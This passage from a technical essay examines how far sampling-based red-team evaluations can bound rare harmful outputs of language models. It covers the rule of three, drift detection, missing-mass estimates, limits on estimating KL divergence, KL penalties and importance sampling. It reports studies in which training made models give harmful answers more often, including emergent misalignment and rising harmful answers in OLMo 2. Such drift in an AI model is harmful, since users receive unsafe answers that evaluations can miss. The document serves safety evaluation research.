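If each of $N$ independent rollouts lands in $E$ with probability $p$, the chance that none does is $(1-p)^N$. When none does, the 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance equals 5 percent. If $p$ were any larger, the $N$ rollouts would include at least one harmful answer more than 95 percent of the time.

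$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$ for small $p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a particular complication never happens because they had not yet seen it.

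*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the limit is 0.14 percent. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 times has a 73 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT test. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is 99.97 percent, and if drift raises that rate a hundredfold, the chance is still 97 percent.

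A test with no failures also sets no lower limit on the failure rate, since the standard exact confidence interval then starts at zero (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). Two such tests therefore can't be used to estimate the drift ratio. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to write more secure code, where 2,000 rollouts per model typically contain no failures. Both the original and fine-tuned models' failure rates are then probably below 0.15 percent, but the fine-tuned model's rate could be a hundredth of the original's or a hundred times as high.

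A much larger hypothetical test spreads a million rollouts evenly over 10,000 prompts. If none is harmful, the average rate of harmful outputs over those prompts is at most 3 in a million. But each prompt received only 100 rollouts, so the limit for any one prompt is 3 percent. The two limits are consistent because one prompt with a 3 percent rate adds only 3 in a million to the average. The event in the running example could have become almost 30,000 times as probable on one of these prompts.

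The limit for deployment is also looser than 3 in a million, even if the testers drew their prompts at random from real traffic. Harm might come from a small share of prompts that nearly always elicit it, and the testers had only 10,000 chances to draw one. Without further assumptions, the limit on the average over all traffic is 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 harmful answers a day instead of 3,000. Testing a million different prompts once each would lower the limit for traffic to 3 in a million, but the testers would learn almost nothing about any single prompt.

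Training rollouts are weaker evidence than test rollouts, because the model changes while it produces them. If the million rollouts came from 1,000 training steps of 1,000 rollouts each, the limit of 3 in a million applies to the event's average probability over 1,000 versions of the model. The last batch alone gives a limit of 3 in 1,000, and it came from the version before the final update. An event whose probability rose to 1 in 1,000 just before the last batch would be absent from that batch 37 percent of the time.

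### Detecting a change

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about $3/p$ rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event of probability $p$ at least once. An event with probability one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 rollouts, and one with probability one in a million requires about 3 million.

Seeing one harmful answer is only weak evidence of drift, though. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer has either stayed at one in a million or risen to one in 10,000. An evaluator who samples 30,000 rollouts is only about five times as likely to see exactly one harmful answer if the probability has risen as if it has not. After the hundredfold rise, the evaluator would expect about three.

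Measuring drift properly means comparing two rates. Let the event have probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference model and $p$ under the trained model, and draw $N$ rollouts from each. For rare events, the variance of each observed rate is about the true rate divided by $N$, so the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{(\varepsilon+p)/N}$. A test at the usual 5 percent significance level reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time (its power), the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors larger:

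$$|p-\varepsilon|=(1.96+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon+p}{N}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\approx\frac{7.85\,(\varepsilon+p)}{(p-\varepsilon)^2}$$

For one in a million against two in a million, this is $7.85\times 3\times10^{-6}/10^{-12}$, or about 24 million rollouts per model.

| Drift ratio from one in a million (illustrative) | Rollouts needed per model | Expected harmful answers, reference model | Expected harmful answers, trained model |
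|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 million | 47 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 78 million | 78 | 118 |
| 2 | 24 million | 24 | 47 |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 81,000 | 0.08 | 8 |

A developer with a million rollouts from each model can thus expect to detect a tenfold drift but will nearly always miss a doubling. The first row applies to safety training. Showing that safety training halved the rate of a harmful answer takes twice as many rollouts as showing that other training doubled it.

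An evaluator who already knows the reference rate exactly needs only about 10 million rollouts of the trained model to detect a doubling. These figures are for a single prompt, or for an average over a fixed mix of prompts. Checking each of 10,000 prompts separately for a doubling would take 240 billion rollouts per model. For any given drift ratio, the number of rollouts needed also grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so a one-in-a-billion event needs a thousand times as many as a one-in-a-million event. These figures also assume that the judge makes no mistakes, and at such low rates even a few wrong labels could outnumber the real events.

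### Outputs that have not appeared yet

The rule of three applies to an event that the evaluator has defined in advance. Evaluators may also want to know how much probability belongs to outputs they haven't seen at all, whatever those turn out to be. Statisticians call this the missing mass. If $S$ is the set of distinct outputs that have appeared in $N$ rollouts, the missing mass is

$$M_N=\sum_{y\notin S}\pi(y)$$

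The usual estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of outputs that did not appear in the sample, is the Good–Turing estimate. It equals the fraction of rollouts whose output appeared exactly once. If ten rollouts contain answer A five times, B three times, and C and D once each, the estimate is 2/10.

To see why this works, consider an output with probability $\pi(y)$. It appears exactly once in $N$ rollouts with probability $N\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))^{N-1}$. Adding up over outputs and dividing by $N$ gives the expected value of the estimate:

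$$\mathbb{E}[G_N]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(1-\pi(y)\big)^{N-1}=\mathbb{E}[M_{N-1}]$$

The sum is the chance of drawing an output that does not appear in the other $N-1$ rollouts. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) describes this as a leave-one-out test, in which the evaluator sets aside each rollout in turn and checks whether its output appears among the rest.

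The missing-mass estimate is accurate but useless when applied to whole answers. The ordinary 200-token answer from the first section had a probability of about seven in ten billion, so even a million rollouts of such answers would contain hardly any repeats, and the estimated missing mass would be close to 100 percent. The next answer would almost certainly be a new string, but it would probably be another wording of the same refusal.

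Evaluators therefore need to sort outputs into classes before counting. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model could name. They asked each of several models 30,000 times for 20 theorems, and counted two names as the same theorem if both led to the same reference page. They then used a smoothed version of Good–Turing, which is less erratic when extrapolating far beyond the sample. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than a GPT-4o model (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

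Classes can also be too fine for the number of samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) grouped answers that imply each other into classes, typically using ten answers per question. The Good–Turing formula estimates the total number of classes as $kN/(N-f_1)$, where $N$ is the number of answers, $k$ is the number of classes seen and $f_1$ is the number seen once. If all ten answers fall into different classes, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues switch to another estimate.

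With sensible classes, the missing mass does limit unseen harm. If none of the observed classes is harmful, the total probability of harmful answers cannot exceed the missing mass. The trouble is precision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any distribution. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|M_N-G_N|\le\frac1N+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

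With a million rollouts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 times the probability of the event in the running example. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 26 trillion rollouts. For harm that a judge can recognize, the rule of three gives a far tighter bound.

A better estimator might have a smaller margin, but Mossel and Ohannessian prove that none can guarantee a small *relative* error for every distribution. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that differ only in how they divide a small probability between two rare outputs. Both distributions can produce the same sample, yet the missing mass is 40 percent larger in one. An estimator gives the same estimate whenever the sample is the same, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Good–Turing does achieve a small relative error when the distribution has a heavy tail,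 with many rare classes whose probabilities fall off slowly. Classes of model output may well have such a tail, but an evaluator would have to assume this about the part of the distribution that nobody has seen.

### What samples can prove about KL

A similar limit applies to KL itself. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider two distributions $P$ and $Q$. The evaluator knows $P$ completely, so can compute any probability under it, but has only $N$ samples from $Q$. From these the evaluator calculates a number $B$, intended as a lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. The method must be distribution-free, meaning that for every possible $P$ and $Q$, $B$ is at most the true KL with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem states that for $N\ge2$ and any $P$ and $Q$,

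$$B\le\ln N\quad\text{with probability at least }1-4\delta$$

For the KL that training penalizes, $P$ is the trained model and $Q$ is the reference model. The same limit applies to forward KL if the evaluator instead knows the reference model and can only sample from the trained one. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states a weaker version of the limit for evaluators who can only sample from both.

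The proof replaces $Q$ with a mixture that is hard to tell apart from it:

$$\tilde Q=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)Q+\frac1N P$$

Every output's probability under $\tilde Q$ is at least $1/N$ of its probability under $P$. No log-ratio therefore exceeds $\ln N$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)\le\ln N$. The method must also work for $\tilde Q$, so it returns a number above $\ln N$ on samples from $\tilde Q$ with probability at most $\delta$.

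Each draw from $\tilde Q$ comes from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. All $N$ draws come from $Q$ with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least 1/4. In that case, the samples are distributed exactly like samples from $Q$. So if the method returns more than $\ln N$ with probability $f$ on samples from $Q$, it does so with probability at least $f/4$ on samples from $\tilde Q$. Therefore $f/4\le\delta$, and $f\le4\delta$.

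A million samples therefore cannot reliably certify a KL above 13.8 nats, however large it really is. Certifying 20 nats, the larger budget in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, would take about 485 million samples. Safety evaluators usually want to show that the KL is small, which samples from $Q$ alone cannot do. Suppose $Q$ almost never produces some output to which $P$ gives a small probability. Lowering $Q$'s probability for that output further would almost never change the samples, but it could make the KL arbitrarily large.

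These limits apply when the evaluator has only samples from $Q$. Developers normally have both models, so they can compute each rollout's log-ratio and average the results, as the sampled KL penalty does. The error of that average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, even if the KL is large. McAllester and Stratos prove a guarantee of this kind for cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln Q(y)$ over samples from $P$, provided that $-\ln Q(y)$ has a known maximum. The movie-review estimate by Amini and colleagues, 6.76 nats from 512 rollouts, exceeds $\ln 512 \approx 6.24$.

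Scoring a particular harmful answer once with each model shows how far its probability has drifted, such as a hundredfold rise from one in a trillion to one in ten billion. But the event covers all harmful answers, which are far too many to score, and ordinary sampling rarely produces even one. The $3/N$ limit on the event's probability therefore still applies, unless the evaluator uses importance sampling to draw harmful answers from a model that writes them often.

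## Does the unsampled tail move in practice?

Even if a test finds no harmful answers, their probability could have risen a lot, but the result gives no reason to think it did. How much the probability of a rare harmful output drifts depends on how much training on common outputs indirectly changes it.

### A lookup table and a network

In the simplest kind of model, almost nothing carries over. Imagine a lookup table with one adjustable score $s_y$ for every complete answer to every prompt, where an answer's probability is

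$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s_{y'}}}$$

Suppose training reinforces one sampled answer $y$ with a step of size $\eta$, which is negative if the answer scored badly. The derivative of $\ln\pi(y)$ with respect to another answer's score $s_z$ is $-\pi(z)$, so that score changes by

$$\Delta s_z=-\eta\,\pi(z)$$

If $z$ has a probability of one in a million, its score moves by a millionth of the step. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must add up to one, but all the rare unsampled answers rise or fall by nearly the same factor. For example, if the total probability of the sampled answers rises from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, each of the others becomes about a tenth as probable, and if it falls to 99 percent instead, each becomes about ten times as probable. The probabilities of answers to other prompts don't change.

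A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and uses it to score every possible next token. Each token $z$ has its own list $w_z$ of the same length, and its score is the inner product $w_z\cdot h$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Since all tokens share $h$, a change to $h$ that raises one token's score also changes the scores of the others.

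Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, work out the effect for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They simplify by letting training adjust $h$ directly. If both answers are single tokens, the loss depends on the gap between their scores, $(w_+-w_-)\cdot h$, so training moves $h$ in the direction $w_+-w_-$. The score of any third token then changes by

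$$\Delta s_z=\eta\;w_z\cdot(w_+-w_-)$$

Unlike the lookup-table formula, this one doesn't contain $\pi(z)$, so a token with a probability of one in a million moves just as far as a common token with the same vector. Reinforcement learning on a sampled token $y$ gives the same formula with $w_y-\bar w$ in place of $w_+-w_-$, where $\bar w$ is the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors.

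The table uses invented two-number vectors for a model that learns to prefer "No" over "Never". Here $w_+-w_-$ is $(0.5,\,-1)$.

| Token (illustrative) | Vector | Change in score for $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $(1,\,0)$ | +0.5 |
| No (preferred) | $(-1,\,0)$ | −0.5 |
| Never | $(-1.5,\,1)$ | −1.75 |

"No" gains 1.25 on "Never", as intended. But moving away from "Never" also means moving away from disagreement in general, so the odds of "Yes" against "No" rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. (Training also changes the vectors for "No" and "Never" themselves, which the table leaves out.)

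Rare and common tokens get their probabilities from the same hidden state. A KL penalty on common tokens therefore discourages a change in that state that makes a rare token more likely, if the change also alters the relative odds of the common tokens. This is probably the best reason to expect a sampled penalty to limit changes in the probabilities of unsampled outputs, at least on the training prompts.

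A small experiment shows that, unlike in a lookup table, changing a network's answers for some inputs can also change its answers for others. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a color given a point on a plane and a trigger word. Once it did so perfectly, they retrained it with the colors flipped, but only for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other kind of word fell to zero.

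### Preferred answers that lose probability

Preference training can make the preferred answer less probable, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The loss only requires the gap between the preferred and rejected answers to grow, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability has to go to other outputs.

They produced the effect in runs that each used a single prompt asking the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85 percent to 1 percent at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Versions of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. The probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes".

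The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt and was then trained to prefer refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts, so most of the training pushed one refusal down relative to another. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs whose answers had the least similar hidden states prevented the fall.

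So correct labels don't guarantee that indirect updates make the model safer. The result is harder to apply to a sampled KL penalty. DPO does use a reference model, but its loss contains log-ratios only for the two answers in each pair, and Razin and colleagues collected those answers once, before training. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new rollouts, so as compliance became common it would appear in them, and the reward and the penalty would both act to reduce it. Compliance was also common from the start in these experiments, at about a quarter of Llama's answers. A one-in-a-million answer could become much more likely before it appeared in new rollouts.

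### From none in 50,000 to one in 100

The most direct measurement of a rare harmful output during reinforcement learning comes from *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire. The study compared versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), before, during and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It used one harmful request from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which asks for something harmful to say, in at most 50 words, when expecting one's parents to throw a huge birthday party.

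Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 rollouts, so by the rule of three its rate of harmful answers was below about one in 16,700, with 95 percent confidence. Dividing the later rates by that upper limit gives the smallest drift ratio consistent with the test.

| Share of the reinforcement-learning run completed | Harmful answers | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 in 50,000 rollouts | 1 by definition |
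| 5 percent | 0 in 50,000 rollouts | Unknown |
| 30 percent | 1 in 300 | At least about 56 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 100 | At least about 170 |

Most of the measured rise came between the second and third rows. A developer who checked the early checkpoint with 50,000 rollouts would have found nothing wrong. But when Aranguri and McGrath exaggerated the difference between that checkpoint and the original model, 1 in 25 answers was harmful, which shows that the change was already under way.

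This drift is large, but it is for a single mild request, which Aranguri and McGrath used to demonstrate a detection method. Other requests may have drifted much less. The harm is also slight. Typical answers from the exaggerated model include telling someone that their birthday is meaningless, and one answer labeled harmful included a note declining the request.

The sampling settings are a more serious problem. Aranguri and McGrath used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95 percent and a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token probability to the power $1/0.7$ and rescales, making likely tokens more likely. Together these settings can keep a token that isn't rare from appearing in the samples.

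Suppose the first token either refuses or begins to comply, and the compliant token has a probability of 11 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, that probability falls to 4.8 percent. The refusal alone then passes the 95 percent threshold, so the compliant token is never sampled. If training raises the compliant token's probability to 12 percent before temperature is applied, it has 5.5 percent afterward and the sampler keeps it. If about a fifth of compliant openings lead to a harmful answer, the measured rate of harmful answers rises from zero to about one in 100, while the true drift ratio is only 1.09.

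Real refusals vary in wording and can turn into compliance at many different tokens, so the actual distortion is probably less extreme. Even so, the figure of 170 is a lower limit only for a model that runs with these sampling settings. It matters to users of such a model, because their risk on this request did rise that much, but it doesn't show that the event's probability rose as much under the full distribution.

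### Whether a penalty was acting

It is also unclear how much the KL penalty affected the result, because the strength used for this model is not public. The model's documentation page, Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct*, does not list it. The nearest evidence is the training command for a larger model in the same family, given in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*. That command sets $\beta$ to 0.01 and selects the $k_3$ estimator, although Ai2 has also given the strength as 0.1. Ai2 trained both models with GRPO, and its code logs $\beta$ times the KL summed over the answer's tokens, according to Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

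Using GRPO doesn't imply a KL penalty. The penalty's default strength is zero in Hugging Face's popular implementation, and the *TRL documentation* describes leaving it out as common practice. The 1B run probably had one, judging from how Ai2 trained the related 32B model.

The reference model is uncertain too. Ai2 trained the final 1B model from a checkpoint named RLVR1, which suggests an earlier round of reinforcement learning. If Ai2 reset the reference between the rounds, the penalty in the second round would not have counted any drift from the first.

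Even a strong penalty would have had no direct effect on the birthday request unless Ai2 included that request in training. The reinforcement-learning data for this family of models consists of math problems and instructions with checkable constraints. Computing the KL exactly on the birthday request wouldn't have changed much either, because a rise in probability from one in 16,700 to one in 100 requires a KL of at least 0.041 nats, which at $\beta=0.01$ subtracts about 0.0004 from the reward.

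One possible cause is the request's 50-word limit. Rewarding a model for meeting stated constraints might make it more likely to answer any request that contains one, harmful or not. Aranguri and McGrath didn't test this. To measure the penalty's effect, someone would have to repeat the run at several values of $\beta$ and test the same requests each time, preferably without truncated sampling.

Ai2's own safety scores also fell during training. The scores average several tests, and higher is safer.

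| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

The 32B model had a sampled KL penalty during reinforcement learning and still lost 6 points in that stage. This is fairly good evidence that a weak penalty does not preserve safety behavior in general. The penalty may still have helped, since the model might have lost more without it.

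The 1B model's distance from a perfect score grew by about a quarter, from 10.1 to 12.4 points. A developer who saw only that change would have no reason to suspect that harmful answers to one particular request had risen from none in 50,000 to one in 100.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested KL penalties more carefully against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when asked for everyday advice. The model wasn't trained to give harmful advice, so the change must come from indirect updates.

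Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers from one field at a time (code, law, medicine or security). They then asked it 24 general questions repeatedly and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged misaligned after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 added to the loss.

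| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Law | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medicine | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty removed more than 90 percent of the misalignment on general questions in every row. This supports the idea that restraining a model on its training text also restrains it elsewhere. But even with the penalty, models gave misaligned answers to these questions about 5 to 28 times as often as the original model, which did so 0.08 percent of the time. These ratios are rough, because 0.08 percent probably reflects only a couple of answers, and each figure comes from a single training run.

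Some of the protection may come from the model learning less. The penalty also reduced harmful answers within the training domain, by 31 to 62 percent. In a separate test, Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. It reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the swapped problems without the penalty, but only 0 or 1 percent with it. But on questions in Faroese, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty than without it.

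Kaczér and colleagues computed this penalty at every token of the training answers, including harmful answers that would rarely have appeared in the original model's rollouts. A sampled KL penalty is instead computed on rollouts from the model being trained. But reinforcement learning also draws its updates from those rollouts, so in both cases the penalty acts on the text the model learns from. It is hard to say which of these points matters more.

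They did run GRPO with a penalty, on grade-school math. A 3-billion-parameter model started at 66.33 percent accuracy and reached 87.66 percent with $\beta=0.1$ and 90.66 percent without the penalty. But they measured only accuracy, so the experiment gives no evidence about harmful answers.

The protection may also be fragile. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that this happens because a model needs a smaller weight change to become harmful in general than to become harmful in only one field, and because the general solution is more stable. If they are right, a penalty can hold a model at the narrow solution while it is applied, but later training without it can undo the effect.

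These experiments use only bad training data, which makes the harm common enough to measure. Developers are more likely to have a few bad examples in a mostly good dataset. Goodfire tested this with a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad. The model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 rollouts when a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do. None of the experiments with a penalty measured how the penalty changes rates that low, so the 90 percent reductions in the table may not carry over to them.

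### Penalizing drift on other prompts

A developer can also compute the penalty on prompts chosen for safety, separately from the training task. Azarbal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and added a KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful and harmless conversation:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on the task}+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

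Here $A$ is the set of safety examples. The penalty uses reverse KL, as in reinforcement learning, but the developer chooses which prompts it applies to. Training on a task can then change the model's behavior on the task's own prompts without penalty, while the penalty opposes indirect changes on the safety prompts.

This worked better than mixing the same 300 examples into the training data, and better than several more complicated methods. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that a model trained on the examples learns their particular answers, whereas the penalty requires it to keep its whole distribution close to the reference model's. The data may also explain part of the difference, since the researchers said that some of the answers meant to be good were not very good. Even with this penalty, improving general behavior meant learning less of the task.

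Coverage is the main weakness. A second experiment by Azarbal and colleagues used a small Gemma model that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers to math problems. On the kind of problem the model had trained on, only safety examples about that same kind of problem prevented this, while examples about capital cities did not. More generally, they found that narrow safety data protected mainly related subjects, though the results in this experiment varied a lot between runs. So a developer using this method has to guess in advance which subjects are at risk. Each example also tests the model along only one particular text, so the penalty, like a sampled penalty, can miss a harmful continuation that none of the examples includes.

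### When the training data is harmless

Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. The training data contained only correct answers, and in some examples the user proposed the answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at the math, but it also began to confirm incorrect answers to problems it could solve when asked directly. It did the same to a lesser extent for capital cities and medical questions.

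For comparison, Kaczér and colleagues also trained Qwen on harmless answers in their four fields. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions went from 0.08 percent to 0.33 percent after training on law, 0.12 percent after security and zero after medicine. The counts are too small to distinguish the security and medicine results from no change. After training on code, the rate rose to 1.34 percent, about 17 times the original, and misaligned answers to coding questions rose from 2.96 to 14.64 percent.

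Part of the rise in the code figures may come from a general loss of coherence, since the judge rated about a tenth of the model's answers after this training incoherent. The runs also used supervised training without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* gives some reason to expect smaller side effects when a model trains on its own rollouts, but the OLMo 2 models became less safe during reinforcement learning on math and instruction-following tasks that contained nothing obviously harmful.

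## Estimating a rare event by sampling from a less safe model

Ordinary sampling gave only an upper limit on the original OLMo 2 model's rate of harmful answers to the birthday request. Importance sampling, the reweighting that RePULSe uses in training, can estimate such a rate from far fewer samples by drawing them from a second model, called the proposal, that often produces harmful answers.

### Reweighting the samples

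Let $\pi$ be the model under test, $p=\pi(E)$ the probability to estimate, and $q$ the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ gives

$$p=\sum_{y\in E}\pi(y)=\sum_{y\in E}q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[1_E(y)\,w(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $1_E$ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for the rest, and $w$ is the answer's weight. The evaluator draws $N$ answers from the proposal, has a judge pick out the harmful ones, scores those with both models, and computes

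$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}1_E(y_i)\,w(y_i)$$

As long as the proposal assigns nonzero probability to every harmful answer the tested model could write, each term has expected value $p$ and the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose, in the running example, the proposal always writes the one-in-100,000 compliant opening and then lets the tested model continue. Harmful answers now have probability 0.1 instead of one in a million, and each has a weight of $10^{-5}$. If 100 of 1,000 samples are harmful, the estimate is $100\times10^{-5}/1{,}000$, or one in a million. If 93 are, it is 0.93 in a million. A thousand ordinary rollouts would almost certainly contain no harmful answer.

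Because the samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1N\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[1_E\,w^2\big]-p^2\Big)$$

To see what makes it large, let $r=q(E)$, and let $\pi_E$ and $q_E$ be the two models' distributions over harmful answers only, rescaled to add up to one. Inside the event, $w=\frac{p}{r}\cdot\frac{\pi_E}{q_E}$. Substituting this and dividing by $p^2$ gives

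$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2(\pi_E\,\|\,q_E)}{r}\right]$$

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use this split to design proposals in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The first term is large when the proposal seldom produces harmful answers, and the second is large when the proposal makes some harmful answers much more probable but not others. In the example, the first term is 9 and the second is zero, so 1,000 samples give a relative standard error of 9.5 percent. Ordinary sampling is the case $q=\pi$, where $r=p$, and it would need about 111 million samples for the same accuracy.

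The ideal proposal makes both terms zero:

$$q^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,1_E(y)}{p}$$

The ideal proposal produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every importance weight then equals $p$, the tested model's probability of giving a harmful answer, so a single sample gives $p$ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains $p$, but a good proposal should approximate it.

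### How an estimate comes out too low

Suppose now that most of the harm comes from answers that begin as refusals and then help anyway. The proposal readily produces harmful answers that comply openly, but it rarely writes these false refusals.

| Harmful answers (illustrative) | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open compliance | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.000001 |
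| False refusals | 9 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 |

The total is still one in a million, and the estimator is right on average across many runs. But 99 percent of runs with 1,000 samples contain no false refusal and give an estimate of about one in 10 million, a tenth of the true value. In most of the remaining runs, one false refusal adds $0.09/1{,}000$ to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high.

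The computed standard error doesn't warn the evaluator that the estimate is unreliable. In a run without false refusals, about 100 harmful answers all have the same weight, so the standard error computed from the samples is 9.5 percent, while the true figure is about 900 percent. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that using the computed variance to check an estimate is flawed in general. For any small tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the computed variance very probably falls below the tolerance, even if the estimate is still far off. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, but they also show the check failing in a simple simulation with up to a million samples.

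Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. A share below about 1 percent would suggest that the sample is large enough. This test detects when an estimate depends on one or two huge weights, but not when the sample has missed them. In the example, each of the 100 open answers has a share of about 1 percent, so the sample from a single run looks large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample.

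Long answers make uneven weights more likely, because an answer's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios. If the tested model gives each token in a 100-token answer 5 percent more probability than the proposal does, the answer's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131.

### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the number of samples needed is roughly

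$$N\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,q)}$$

This divergence compares the tested model's distribution over *harmful answers only* with the proposal. It is neither the KL between the two whole models nor the KL that training penalizes. Since $q=r\,q_E$ inside the event, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,q)=\ln\frac1r+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,q_E)$$

When the proposal always writes the compliant opening, the second part is zero and the formula gives ten samples, enough to expect one harmful answer. For ordinary sampling, it gives $1/p$, or a million. With false refusals, the KL is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.00001}$, about 10.3 nats, so the formula gives about 29,000 samples.

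By the theorem, the average relative error is small when an evaluator draws many times more samples than the formula gives. With many times fewer, the estimate is probably below the true value, which would make the model look safer than it is. How many times more or fewer depends on how much the log-weights vary among harmful answers. In the example they vary a lot, and 29,000 samples are too few because a false refusal appears only once in 100,000.

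Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give a sharper condition, which is that the sample size must be much larger than $w(y)/p$ for nearly all the harmful answers that the tested model would write. For false refusals that ratio is 90,000, which correctly implies that several hundred thousand samples are needed. They also prove that getting more and more harmful answers from the proposal doesn't guarantee that the estimate is converging.

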